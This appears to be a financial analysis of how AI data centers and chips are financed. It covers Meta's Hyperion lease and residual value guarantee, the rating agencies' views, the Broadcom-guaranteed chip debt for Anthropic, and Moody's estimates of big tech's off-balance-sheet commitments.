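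S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* (2025) gives the campus's planned capacity as 2,064 megawatts. That makes the development cost about $13 million per megawatt, close to the usual price of a data center without its computers. At the equipment prices in Van Nieuwerburgh's slides, filling the campus with computers would cost another $58 billion, nearly five times the rent for the first four years. The cost of new chips could therefore matter more than the rent when Meta decides whether to renew.

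Meta will lease the whole campus on these terms:

| Term | What Meta agreed |
|---|---|
| Start of the leases | 2029 |
| First period | Four years, with total rent of about $12.3 billion |
| Renewals | At Meta's option, for up to 20 years in total |
| Guarantee | Covers the first 16 years of operations |
| Guaranteed value | About $28 billion at first, falling over time |

The blogger findvalue23 writes in *Study* that Meta must start paying rent on 1 June 2029 even if the campus is unfinished, though it would gradually get credits in return. Meta would also cover any costs above 105% of the budget. On those terms, the lenders would bear little of the construction risk described earlier for the hypothetical SPV.

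Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* reported in September 2025, well before closing, that the guarantee had set off intense competition among lenders to finance the deal.

The lenders needed the guarantee because four years of rent under the first lease would fall $15 billion short of the debt, even before interest. The next table assumes 6% interest on the debt and steady rent of about $3.1 billion a year, all of which goes to the lenders.

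| End of lease period | Debt still owed |
|---|---|
| Start of the first lease, 2029 | $27.3 billion |
| First period, 2033 | $21.0 billion |
| Second period, 2037 | $13.1 billion |
| Third period, 2041 | $3.0 billion |
| Fourth period, 2045 | None |

On these assumptions, Meta would have to renew three times before the lenders were fully repaid. Repayment would take longer if some of the rent went to the venture's owners. This probably explains why the guarantee lasts 16 years. With four-year leases, it covers every date on which Meta could leave before the 20 years are up.

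### What Meta would pay if it left

If Meta left in 2033, its payment would depend on the value of the campus and on how far the guaranteed amount had fallen by then. The table compares the starting guarantee of $28 billion with an assumed lower guarantee of $22 billion, which is still slightly more than the remaining debt in the example.

| Value of the campus in 2033 | Payment if the guaranteed amount is still $28 billion | Payment if it has fallen to $22 billion |
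|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $8 billion | $2 billion |
| $10 billion | $18 billion | $12 billion |

In the bottom right case, the $10 billion from a sale and Meta's $12 billion are enough to repay the lenders' $21 billion. Meta bears most of the loss in value, much as if it had owned the campus, although it signed a lease for only four years.

The guarantee also makes Meta more likely to use its option to renew, because leaving costs more the further the building's value falls. In the same case, Meta could pay $12 billion and lose the campus, or pay about $12.3 billion in rent over the next four years and keep using it. It would have to buy new computers to benefit much from staying, but even a half-used campus might be better than none.

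When the leases begin, Meta's balance sheet will show much less than the debt that paid for the campus. At 5% interest, four years of rent have a present value of about $10.9 billion, or 40% of that debt. If Meta had to count all 20 years at the same rent, the liability would be about $38 billion. The higher figure would overstate what Meta is obliged to pay, because it can leave earlier, but the lower one leaves out any rent after the fourth year and any payment under the guarantee.

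In its accounts for the first quarter of 2026, Meta again described payments under the guarantee as not probable and recorded no liability for them. It put its maximum possible loss from the venture at $45.99 billion, which includes the first leases, the full guaranteed amount, its investment so far and the money it still expects to contribute. Meta would lose the full sum only if it paid its rent and then left, and the campus was worth nothing.

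### The auditor's warning

A further accounting judgment keeps the venture's own debt off Meta's balance sheet. A company must normally consolidate a business it controls, which means including all of that business's debts in its accounts. For a venture like Hyperion, control depends largely on who can direct the activities that most affect its financial results.

Meta concluded that the venture's results depend most on decisions about finding new tenants or selling buildings. Because Meta does not have the power to make those decisions, it does not consolidate the venture, even though it manages the construction, will look after the property, and will be the only tenant.

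Meta's auditor, EY, accepted this conclusion but listed it as a critical audit matter, the label US auditors use for important parts of the accounts that required especially difficult judgment. The label does not mean EY found an error, and EY approved the accounts without reservation. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) quotes EY's description of the work as "especially challenging" and advises investors to read it as a sign that the decision was close.

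EY's warning concerned control of the venture and did not directly address whether Meta should record a liability for the guarantee, but the two questions are related. Decisions about new tenants matter most if Meta leaves, yet Meta reports no liability for the guarantee because it does not consider a payment probable. Both positions can be correct under the rules, since an unlikely event may still have the largest effect on a venture's results. An investor who believes that Meta will almost certainly stay has less reason to accept that decisions about new tenants matter most, because construction and operation would then matter more.

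Meta says the venture gives it the flexibility to adjust as AI develops, but an unnamed bank analyst quoted by IFR said hyperscalers "simply want to get the cost of building these projects off the balance sheet." Meta could easily have borrowed in its own name, and IFR's columnist noted that it paid more than on its ordinary bonds. The columnist also noted that the new bonds rose by about ten points when trading began. On $27.3 billion of debt, the first buyers gained about $2.7 billion, which suggests that Meta could have offered them a lower return.

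### Moody's and S&P on the guarantee

S&P examined the same contracts in October 2025, when Beignet hired it to rate the debt. S&P had to decide how safe Beignet's bonds were and how much the deal added to Meta's own debt.

It rated the bonds A+, one step below Meta's AA-. *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), by Clifford Chance, a law firm that worked on the deal, helps explain how a four-year lease could support such a high rating. The firm writes that rating agencies give little or no credit for renewals that are up to the tenant. A strong tenant can make up for this by backing the rent with a residual value guarantee (RVG) or a full guarantee of the lease, and the bond's rating then follows the tenant's.

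S&P accepted that the campus's importance to Meta would normally be a reason to count the venture's borrowing as Meta's debt. It left the borrowing out because the contracts gave Meta enough freedom to leave. It also added nothing for the guarantee, citing "significant headroom" between the guaranteed amount and an outside appraiser's valuation of the campus. If the campus is worth much more than the guaranteed amount, Meta can leave without paying anything under the guarantee.

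Moody's was more skeptical in February 2026. It said it might add to a company's adjusted debt if the reported liability understated the cash the company was likely to pay through renewals, a residual value guarantee or both. Gonzales told IFR that the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction." This is compatible with his defense of the companies over the $662 billion, because that sum will appear on their balance sheets as the leases begin, while the renewals and the guarantee may stay off for years afterward.

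Moody's and S&P disagreed less than IFR's headline implied. S&P had also said that it might adjust Meta's debt later, whatever the accounting rules required, and Moody's had not yet adjusted anything and planned to judge each deal separately. The main difference was that S&P looked at whether Meta would owe money if it left, while Moody's also considered the rent Meta would pay if it stayed. A high appraisal addresses S&P's concern, but that rent is still left out of Meta's debt.

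S&P relies on Meta's support when rating the bonds but values the guarantee at zero when measuring Meta's debt. It can reasonably do both, because a guarantee can be valuable to lenders even if Meta will probably never have to pay it, just as fire insurance is valuable to a homeowner whose house will probably never burn down. An insurer doesn't set aside the full price of every house it covers, but it does set something aside, which is a reason to count the guarantee as more than zero. Lenders also competed to lend after Meta offered the guarantee, which suggests that they did not want to depend on the appraisal alone.

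Other deals show more of the tenant's commitment on its balance sheet. KBRA wrote that repayment of the $14 billion of notes for Oracle's Michigan campus did not rely on a lease renewal, so most of Oracle's commitment will appear on its balance sheet when the lease begins. KBRA gave the notes a preliminary rating of BBB, well below Hyperion's A+, and expected the project's income to exceed its debt payments by an average of only 13%. The Michigan notes are therefore riskier than Hyperion's despite the simpler lease, largely because Oracle is financially weaker than Meta.

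The disagreement also raised suspicions about why only S&P had rated the Hyperion debt. IFR's columnist thought the February report explained Moody's absence. That is possible, but Gonzales said Moody's was responding to disclosures Meta had made earlier that month, long after the bond sale. Clifford Chance advises developers that choosing a rating agency is part of designing a deal, because agencies treat the same lease terms differently. It cites two projects by one developer, on similar terms, that came to market about six weeks apart. Moody's rated one a step higher than S&P and Fitch rated the other, so Moody's is not always the stricter agency, although the project it rated also had a stronger lease.

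### What the campus would be worth without Meta

S&P's case for ignoring the guarantee depends on the campus's value when Meta leaves. That value could be very different from an appraisal made while Meta was committed to the project and AI companies were short of capacity.

As a rough estimate, the campus is worth about $31 billion with Meta as the tenant if buyers pay ten times yearly rent, as in the earlier example of the $1 billion building. That is 10% more than the starting guarantee of $28 billion. If a new tenant paid 9% less than Meta, the campus would be worth no more than the guarantee. The guaranteed amount will be lower by 2033. At $22 billion, the rent could fall by 28% before Meta owed anything, but a fall of one-third would still cost it about $1.5 billion.

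The main reason to doubt the appraisal is that Meta would be most likely to leave when the campus was worth least. Suppose there is a 90% chance that demand for AI stays strong, Meta renews and the campus is worth $31 billion, and a 10% chance that demand collapses, Meta leaves and the campus is worth $10 billion. The average value is $28.9 billion, well above a guarantee of $22 billion, but if Meta leaves, it owes the $12 billion difference between the guarantee and what the campus is then worth.

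This example partly supports both agencies. The average cost of the guarantee is only $1.2 billion, so S&P's figure of zero would be close if the chance of a collapse really was that small. But a lender to Meta needs to know whether Meta could pay in the bad case, when its other AI investments would probably be losing value too, and the average does not show this.

Meta might leave even if other companies still wanted data-center space. In that case, another company might pay well for a finished campus with 2,064 megawatts of capacity, especially if new sites still had to wait years for a grid connection. But few companies could use all of it, so the venture might have to divide the campus among several tenants. It might also have to update the equipment.

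Meta's later plans make an early departure less likely. In July 2026 it announced an expansion of Hyperion to 5 gigawatts, at a cost of more than $50 billion, according to Quartz (2026). Meta alone will own the new part. It would probably not spend that much next to a campus it expected to leave in 2033, though it could still keep its own buildings and give up the leased ones if it needed less capacity.

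This supports S&P's view that Meta will not have to pay under the guarantee. It also strengthens the case for counting the renewals, because the more likely Meta is to stay, the more years of rent it will probably pay. The evidence so far favors Moody's argument that $12.3 billion understates Meta's likely payments.

Meta can afford these sums. Its operations generated $32.2 billion in cash in the first quarter of 2026, more than two and a half times the $12 billion payment in the example, though it spent $19 billion of that on property and equipment. Based on the February report, IFR expected no immediate threat to the ratings of Meta, Amazon, Alphabet or Microsoft. It thought stricter treatment of leases posed a greater risk to Oracle, which has a much lower rating.

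### Treatment of the guarantees since February

Meta used the structure again after Moody's warning. In March 2026 it approved a plan to contribute $1.48 billion of data-center assets, mostly land and unfinished construction, to a third party so the two could develop data centers together. In July it announced a venture with the investment firm BlackRock for a campus in El Paso, Texas. Meta again keeps 20% and will lease the whole campus for four years, with four options to extend and a residual value guarantee.

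The El Paso financing included $12.5 billion of debt. FI Desk's *Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre* reported that S&P gave the notes a preliminary A+ rating and that Fitch expected to rate them AA-. IFR's columnist had doubted that other companies could copy Hyperion, because a different auditor might reach a different conclusion about control. Meta was able to repeat the deal in El Paso, but it is still unclear whether a company with another auditor could.

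Moody's does not appear to have made the adjustment it threatened. In September 2026, Gonzales and Drake published a wider count that also included purchase contracts. The five companies' guarantees had grown from $51 billion to $137 billion, according to 杨's Chinese news report *警示AI信用风险，穆迪：美国五大巨头表外义务3年翻至8倍，飙升至2.8万亿美元*. Moody's repeated that the companies were following the rules and that some of the commitments would never lead to a payment.

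S&P has become more worried about Meta's leases, but it does not appear to have changed its treatment of the guarantee. On 30 October 2026 it kept Meta's AA- rating and changed the outlook from stable to negative. *Meta faces S&P downgrade as 2027 AI capex forecast tops $225bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that S&P expected Meta's debt to rise from about 0.1 times its yearly earnings in 2025 to 1.3 times by 2028, past the 1.0 level above which the rating comes under pressure. Both that article and *S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks of the AI spending* (Estrada, 2026) identify leased data centers as the main cause.

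S&P's reasons also bear on the value of the guarantee. It thought Meta had fewer ways to earn money from AI than its competitors, which can rent spare computing capacity to AI developers and other businesses. Meta replied that its AI spending was already producing better returns for businesses that use its services. If S&P is right, Meta has less use for surplus capacity than other hyperscalers and is more likely to give up a lease. That would make the appraisal more important to S&P's calculation than it was in October 2025. Meta's first chance to leave Hyperion at the end of a lease comes in 2033.

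## The Anthropic financing and debt secured on chips, May to June 2026

A guarantee much like the one Meta gave at Hyperion was also central to the deal that drew many readers' attention to Moody's warnings. Apollo and Blackstone, another investment firm, were raising money to buy chips for Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips, agreed to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stopped paying.

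### From first report to closing

Talks on about $35 billion of financing for Broadcom had been reported by 9 May, judging by the earlier headlines listed under 李's *博通联手阿波罗、黑石打造350亿美元AI融资平台，Anthropic成首个大客户*. On 28 May, according to Srivastava's *Apollo, Blackstone work on $36 billion debt deal for Anthropic* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Apollo and Blackstone were seeking more investors for a debt deal of about $36 billion. The deal would fund the purchase of tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's custom AI chips, which Anthropic would lease. The same day, Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

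According to 董 in *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, Bloomberg reported the $35 billion deal complete on 6 June. Broadcom dates its agreement with Apollo to 8 June in its quarterly accounts, and the companies announced the deal the next day. Apollo (2026) called it the largest private financing ever.

The total probably fell because the largest group of notes shrank. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts that group at $25 billion when Apollo and Blackstone were marketing the debt. At closing it was $24 billion.

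According to Broadcom (2026), the chips will start giving Anthropic more than 1 gigawatt of computing capacity in mid-2026, at sites run by Fluidstack, a cloud company. The Next Web's *Apollo and Blackstone shop a $36bn debt deal* (2026) placed the data centers in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana.

### How the financing works

*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study by the AI research group Epoch AI, describes most of the financing's structure. The other details come from Broadcom's accounts and 董.

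1. Anthropic commits to leasing racks of TPUs for five years.
2. An SPV called AI XPV Platform arranges to borrow $34.5 billion. Atlas SP Partners, a part of Apollo, adds $800 million of its own money and owns the SPV.
3. The SPV draws the loans in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, and buys the racks as they arrive. Epoch AI expects it to have drawn around $24 billion by summer 2027.
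4. Anthropic makes its lease payments to the SPV, which uses them to pay interest and repay the lenders.
5. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. The lenders receive the proceeds of a sale, and Broadcom makes up any shortfall on $30 billion of the notes, up to a maximum of $29 billion.

The staged loans keep the debt roughly in line with the number of racks the lenders could seize. They probably also explain why Broadcom's maximum is lower than the $30 billion it supports, since Anthropic will start paying for the first racks before the last ones arrive.

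Apollo's $800 million is about 2% of the total, compared with the 30% the developer put into the hypothetical building. It would absorb very little of any loss, and Broadcom's guarantee protects most of the debt instead.

| Notes | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support | Reported buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Banks |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Institutional investors, including Apollo's insurer Athene |
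| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | |

Holders of the A1 and A2 notes are also repaid before holders of the B notes if the SPV runs short. The A1 and A2 notes have private ratings in the middle of the investment-grade range, from an agency the news reports do not name. The notes mature in line with the chip leases, according to Longport's *Concerns Over Debt Risk Prompt Bank of America to Downgrade Broadcom*. Bloomberg reported that the B notes sold at full price, but the Financial Times reported that buyers paid 98 to 99 cents on the dollar.

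The B notes pay 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 notes. Epoch AI treats that gap as an upper limit on what Broadcom's promise is worth to investors, because the A2 notes also benefit from being repaid first. On $24 billion, the gap comes to $660 million a year.

Morgan Stanley arranged both this deal and Hyperion. But Meta might have to pay under its Hyperion guarantee if it chose to leave, whereas Broadcom would have to pay only if its customer failed to honor a lease.

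### Lending on chips and lending on buildings

Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers with 1,428 megawatts of capacity for Fluidstack, which will provide Anthropic with space for the chips. Epoch AI describes both these loans and the loans for the chips. Its most detailed example of a building is Lake Mariner, developed by TeraWulf.

| | Chips | Buildings |
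|---|---|---|
| Debt | $34.5 billion | $15.2 billion |
| Debt per megawatt | Up to about $34 million | About $11 million |
| Who pays the SPV | Anthropic | Fluidstack |
| Length of first lease | 5 years | 10 years at Lake Mariner, with two options to add 5 more |
| Who supports the payments | Broadcom | Google |
| Interest | 5.75% on the largest group of notes | 7.75% at Lake Mariner |

The debt on the building carries a higher interest rate than the debt on the chips, although buildings last longer than chips and Google's parent, Alphabet, has a better credit rating than Broadcom. Google's support for each Lake Mariner lease starts only when that lease begins, so it does not help lenders if TeraWulf fails to finish the building. Epoch AI thinks the higher rate reflects possible construction delays and the limits of Google's support.

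Moody's assessment of WULF Compute, the TeraWulf company that appears to own this project, is consistent with that explanation. Moody's assigned the Ba2 rating even though the company must repay principal on a schedule, keep a reserve for debt payments, and collect its income in an account that gives lenders priority. A promise from a very strong company therefore does not guarantee an investment-grade rating, because the rating also depends on which losses the promise covers.

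Lenders who take chips as collateral face less construction risk, but the chips can lose most of their value within a few years. In its research on lending against GPUs and TPUs, KBRA (2026) argues that once the first contract ends, whether customers will still pay an attractive price to use the chips matters more than whether the chips still work. A working chip can be nearly worthless if a newer one does the same job with much less electricity.

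The power shortage can make this worse. If a new chip does twice as much work per watt, a data center with a fixed power supply can double its output by replacing its old chips. Scarce electricity therefore helps an old building keep its tenant, but also gives the tenant a reason to replace old chips. That reason is weaker while new chips are also scarce.

Lenders protect themselves by demanding faster repayment on chip loans. A five-year chip loan may be fully repaid by the end of its term, while the SPV that owns the $1 billion building still owes about three-quarters of its loan after five years, even on the fastest schedule.

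The customer's contract matters more for the same reason. Gorbounov and Amdekar, of the credit research firm Octus, distinguish companies that rent out powered buildings from those that also own the chips. If a tenant leaves, a company that owns only the building can look for a replacement that wants to install its own equipment, while one that also owns the chips has to find a customer that wants those particular chips. By early May 2026, AI infrastructure companies that were unrated or below investment grade had raised more than $107 billion of debt.

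### Loan balance and chip value over five years

Suppose an SPV buys $100 million of chips with $98 million of debt, about the same proportion as in the Anthropic deal. It repays the loan at 6% interest in five equal yearly payments of $23.3 million, using money from a single customer. The table compares the loan with the resale value of the chips if they lose 20% or 40% of their remaining value each year.

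| End of year | Loan balance | Chip value, losing 20% a year | Chip value, losing 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $98 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $81 million | $80 million | $60 million |
| 2 | $62 million | $64 million | $36 million |
| 3 | $43 million | $51 million | $22 million |
| 4 | $22 million | $41 million | $13 million |
| 5 | None | $33 million | $8 million |

If the chips depreciate slowly, they are worth about as much as the loan or more throughout its term. If they depreciate quickly, they are worth less than the loan from the first year to the fourth, with the widest gap at the end of year 2. In either case, the lender loses nothing if the customer makes all five payments.

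If the customer defaults at the end of year 2 and the chips have lost value quickly, selling them leaves a shortfall of $26 million. Suppose the debt is divided as in the Anthropic deal, with a guarantor backing 87% of it, and both parts have been paid down at the same rate. The holders of the guaranteed notes are owed $54 million. They receive $36 million from the sale and $18 million from the guarantor, so they lose nothing. The other lenders lose all of the $8 million they are still owed.

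If the same percentages applied to $34.5 billion of debt, the cost to the guarantor would be about $6.4 billion. Broadcom would have to pay close to its $29 billion maximum only if Anthropic defaulted when the debt was near its peak and the chips were almost worthless.

The lender could also keep the chips and lease them to someone else. If the new customer paid half as much for the last three years, those payments would be worth $31 million at the end of year 2, half of the remaining debt. This is slightly less than the chips would sell for in the fast case, so if rents have halved, leasing the chips again is no safer than selling them.

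The example assumes that the lease repays the whole loan. Bloomberg mentions the chips' long-term value as a secondary source of repayment in the Anthropic deal, so some debt may remain at the end. If the SPV in the example still owed $20 million after five years, the chips' value would cover the debt if they had depreciated slowly, but would fall $12 million short if they had depreciated quickly, even if the customer had made every payment.

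### How long chips keep their value

Companies disagree about which column of the table is more realistic. In its accounts for 2024, Amazon said it would shorten the useful life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five, citing faster progress in AI. Meta said in its 2024 accounts that it would lengthen the life of some of its own to five and a half years. Moody's understands that tenants replace servers used for the most advanced work every four years, which suggests a shorter life, but the old servers may then move to easier tasks.

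The useful life a company gives a chip in its accounts is better evidence of how long it expects to use the chip than of the chip's resale price. If a chip earns steady income for five years and then nothing, a buyer at the end of year 2 should pay somewhat more than half its original price. That would cover most of the $62 million loan in the example. But a lender usually has to sell because a customer has failed, and others may be selling for the same reason.

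Anthropic took the full capacity of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, according to a headline in Capacity's *Inside the $35bn deal* (2026). Colossus 1 opened in 2024, so some of its chips were probably almost two years old. The deal shows that a large customer still wanted chips that old during a shortage, but it is weaker evidence of their value after demand falls.

In May 2026, Friedman wrote in *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt* that no troubled loan had yet tested how much lenders could recover from GPUs. TPUs may be harder to sell than Nvidia's GPUs because fewer companies have written software for them. Google already uses TPUs and would be an obvious buyer, but in a slump it might have enough.

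### What can earn an investment-grade rating

No published source shows that Moody's rated the Anthropic deal or commented on it. The agency that issued the private ratings is unnamed, so it could have been Moody's. News coverage in May mentioned the deal alongside Moody's earlier warnings, but neither Anthropic nor Broadcom is among the five companies whose leases make up the $662 billion.

Moody's did rate at least three other chip loans in 2026. The table gives floating interest rates as margins over SOFR, a benchmark rate for borrowing dollars overnight.

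| Borrower | Amount | Customer | Moody's rating | Floating interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, March | $8.5 billion | Meta | A3 | SOFR + 2.25% |
| Lambda | $926 million | An investment-grade company | Baa2 | SOFR + 3% |
| CoreWeave, May | $3.1 billion | Two companies below investment grade | Ba2 | SOFR + 4.5% |

CoreWeave described its March loan as the first investment-grade financing secured on AI computing equipment and a customer's contract. The loan was rated A3, six steps above CoreWeave's own Ba3. Part of the loan has a fixed interest rate of about 5.9%, and the whole loan matures in March 2032.

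Meta's promise to pay was probably the most important reason for the rating. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) put Meta's contracts at $19 billion or more, over twice the loan. CoreWeave must also pay for electricity, space and staff out of that money, but the margin is large.

The loan's structure also helps protect the lenders. The borrower is a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), which should protect the contract and the chips from CoreWeave's other financial problems. CoreWeave can borrow only about $7.5 billion at first and the rest once the equipment is working reliably, which limits the lenders' exposure while the project is most likely to go wrong.

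Even so, the lenders need someone to run the chips. If CoreWeave failed, Meta would have little reason to keep paying for computing it did not receive. The factors KBRA considers in such loans include the ability to replace the operator, power costs, cash reserves and the risk of relying on few customers. Moody's webinar on GPU financings covered related questions, including the borrower's experience, financial resilience and insurance, and whether a lease can pass to another company.

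The other two loans support the idea that the customer matters most. Pulse 2.0's *Lambda Secures $926 Million GPU Term Loan With Baa2 Investment-Grade Rating* reports that Lambda, a smaller computing provider, also had a customer with an investment-grade rating. CoreWeave's May loan, which CoreWeave (2026) says funds equipment for two customer contracts, did not reach investment grade. Friedman points out that CoreWeave guaranteed the May loan but not the March one. Lenders still charged 2.25 percentage points more in May, or $22.5 million a year for each $1 billion borrowed.

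Friedman concludes that these loans are backed in practice by the customer's ability to pay, and that the chips mainly limit the loss after a default. The comparison is imperfect because the May loan was also sold more widely, to investors who may have wanted a higher return. But the ratings follow the same order as the interest rates, and how widely a loan is sold should have little effect on its rating.

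Friedman also named developments that would prove him wrong, including an insurance policy or similar support that lifted a chip loan to investment grade despite a weak customer. He expected rating agencies to look past such support and judge the customer. A few weeks later, the A1 and A2 notes received investment-grade ratings because of Broadcom's guarantee. His prediction about the agencies therefore looks wrong, but the ratings support his main argument because they again depended on a strong company's promise rather than on the chips.

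### Is the Anthropic debt safe?

The lenders' best argument is Anthropic's revenue growth. Repaying the full $34.5 billion over five years at 6% interest, in equal yearly payments, would cost Anthropic about $8.2 billion a year. That would have been nearly all of its annualized revenue at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about $9 billion. By May 2026 annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, and the payments would have taken about 17% of it.

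Apollo argues that computing capacity is becoming an attractive investment because customers commit to pay for it in advance, cannot do without it and want more than suppliers can provide. Apollo also put its own money at risk. It and Blackstone had sold only about half of the debt to other investors by closing. The buyers of the B notes accepted the risk of Anthropic and its chips without Broadcom's support, but they bought only 13% of the debt and charged considerably more.

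Epoch AI concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to hold back the leading AI companies in the near term. It expects loans to become larger and cheaper if the first ones perform well. This is a reasonable forecast of what lenders will do, but eager lenders can finance too much capacity.

Revenue growth does not show that Anthropic can pay all its bills. The Next Web described the company as not yet profitable in late May. It also has other large commitments, including a separate agreement for chips from 2027 onward, described in Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. Broadcom wrote in its filing on that agreement that Anthropic's use of the capacity was "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success," as quoted in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*.

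For most of the debt, Broadcom's financial strength matters more than Anthropic's. Moody's raised Broadcom's rating to A3 in September 2025 because of its growing AI business, according to *Moody’s upgrades Broadcom’s senior unsecured rating to A3* (2025). Broadcom had $19.6 billion of cash in early May 2026, and its operations generated $10.5 billion in the latest quarter. With that cash and another such quarter, it could pay the $29 billion maximum.

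But the guarantee is most likely to be needed when Broadcom's own business is in trouble. Semiconductors bring in about two-thirds of its revenue, and AI chips have driven the recent growth in semiconductor sales. Broadcom had also promised to buy $128 billion of goods and services, mostly inventory and nearly all in its 2027 and 2028 fiscal years. If demand for AI collapsed, Broadcom might have to honor those orders and pay Anthropic's lenders while its sales were falling.

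According to Capacity, a supplier that takes on its customer's credit risk creates a new kind of concentration risk. The guarantee is also partly like the circular deals between AI companies, because Broadcom is helping a customer finance purchases of chips that Broadcom helps make. Broadcom doesn't have to give Anthropic any money while the payments continue, but it reports sales today and keeps part of the risk for years.

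S&P thought the deal would have a "modestly negative impact" on Broadcom's credit and called the guarantee a "debt-like obligation," according to Newsquawk's summary of a report by The Information. Bank of America lowered its recommendation on Broadcom's debt to neutral. The $29 billion maximum is 43% of the $66.7 billion Broadcom already owed, so S&P's mild wording suggests it expected the actual cost to be far lower.

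One deal of this size would probably not endanger Broadcom, but the companies want the platform to support more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, including chips for OpenAI. The Information estimated that this could mean guarantees on deals for $700 billion of chips, although it considered Broadcom's support in the first deal very limited. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share each time, its maximum guarantees would total $580 billion. Broadcom would not face all of these maximums at once, because customers would be paying off the early leases before the last ones began. By August 2026, Broadcom was in talks to raise more than $60 billion for further chips, as Dina reported in *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (2026).

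## Higher estimates and the shift of risk to lenders, July to December 2026

While Broadcom arranged its second chip financing, the largest technology companies were still raising their spending plans. In July, Google's parent, Alphabet, increased its planned 2026 capital expenditure to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Its shares fell, according to Webull, even though its revenue had grown 24% in a year and its cloud sales 82%.

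The same month, Moody's published new estimates for Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave, which appear in Zhitong Finance's *Moody's warns of AI investment frenzy impacting tech giants' financial soundness*. Moody's raised them again in a report dated 30 November, according to 界面新闻's *穆迪：美国六大云服务商明年AI支出或超1万亿美元，融资风险向贷款机构转移* (2026). 宋 (2026) retells Bloomberg's story about that report in *穆迪警告：美国六大AI企业2027年支出将突破1万亿美元，风险正流向贷款机构*.

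| Moody's estimate for the six companies | 2026 | 2027 | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | $500 billion | $600 billion | Data-center investment |
| July | About $785 billion | Close to $1 trillion | Capital expenditure |
| 30 November | $800 billion | More than $1 trillion | Capital expenditure |

The January estimates are probably narrower than the later ones. Insurance Journal described them as "data center investments", whereas capital expenditure also includes assets such as warehouses and offices. For 2025, Moody's put the six companies' data-center investment at about $400 billion, while CREFC counted $443 billion of capital expenditure at only five large hyperscalers. At the same ratio, the $500 billion that Moody's expected for 2026 would correspond to roughly $550 billion of capital expenditure, and the increase to $800 billion would be about 45% instead of 60%.

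Most of that increase came before July. Between July and November, Moody's added only $15 billion, or 2%, to its estimate for 2026.

The new estimates make the January global forecast of at least $3 trillion look too low. If the six companies spend $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in each of the next four years, they alone will spend $4.8 trillion through 2030, though some of that will go to things other than data centers.

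In July Moody's also said the spending was turning the companies from "asset-light" businesses, which earned high profits from software without owning much equipment, into "asset-heavy" ones. If sales disappoint, a software company can cut its costs fairly quickly, but a company that has filled rented buildings with chips still owes the rent, and the chips lose value even if no one uses them.

The six companies had about $460 billion of direct debt by then. They had also promised about $1.2 trillion in data-center rent, more than $820 billion of it for sites not yet in use. Some were also raising equity, including Alphabet, which had announced plans in June to raise up to $85 billion.

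Moody's still thought Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had some of the strongest balance sheets in the world and were unlikely to lose their investment-grade ratings soon. Customers had signed long-term contracts with the cloud companies for hundreds of billions of dollars, which made future revenue easier to predict. But many of those contracts were with OpenAI and Anthropic, in which the cloud companies had invested. Moody's warned that the industry's leaders increasingly depended on the same few customers and the same assumption that demand would keep growing. If demand falls short of expectations, they could all have trouble at once.

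### The $2.8 trillion outside the balance sheets

In September, Gonzales and Drake added guarantees and purchase commitments to their February count of leases at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026) gives the breakdown.

| Type of commitment | A year-end earlier | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet commenced | $662 billion | More than $1 trillion |
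| Purchase commitments | $528 billion | $1.57 trillion |
| Guarantees | $51 billion | $137 billion |
| Total | $1.24 trillion | About $2.8 trillion |

The total was $350 billion in 2023. Gonzales and Drake thought how fast the commitments grew each quarter deserved as much attention as their size. The $662 billion of leases dates from the end of 2025 and the $2.8 trillion from the middle of 2026, so the leases grew by more than half in about six months.

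For the three types to total $2.8 trillion, the leases must come to about $1.1 trillion. The bank Morgan Stanley separately counted the same amount in leases, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). The bank's total for purchase commitments, $1.7 trillion, is higher than Moody's because it includes the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom.

The five companies had adjusted debt of about $770 billion in mid-2026. Adding the $2.8 trillion in commitments would bring the total to almost $3.6 trillion and greatly exaggerate what they owe. Axios compares the commitments to a family's agreement to rent a vacation house for the next five summers, which a bank would not treat like a mortgage. The debt each kind of commitment creates depends on when the company pays, what it gets in return and whether it has to pay at all.

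| Promise of up to $100 million | Effect on debt |
|---|---|
| Rent spread evenly over 15 years | About $69 million when the lease begins, at 5% interest |
| Chips for delivery next year | None if the company pays from its cash flow, $100 million if it borrows the full price |
| Guarantee with a 5% chance of a $50 million payment | $2.5 million on average, but $50 million if the company has to pay |

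Purchase commitments also overlap with capital expenditure forecasts. If Microsoft orders chips in 2026 for delivery in 2027, their price is included in both its purchase commitments and its expected spending for 2027, so adding the two figures counts the chips twice.

Assuming the same 15-year leases, $1.1 trillion of leases would add roughly $760 billion of debt. If the companies also borrowed a fifth of the price of everything they have ordered, that would add another $314 billion. New debt could therefore total about $1.1 trillion over several years, which is more than the companies owe now but well under half of the headline figure. They will also repay some old debt in the meantime.

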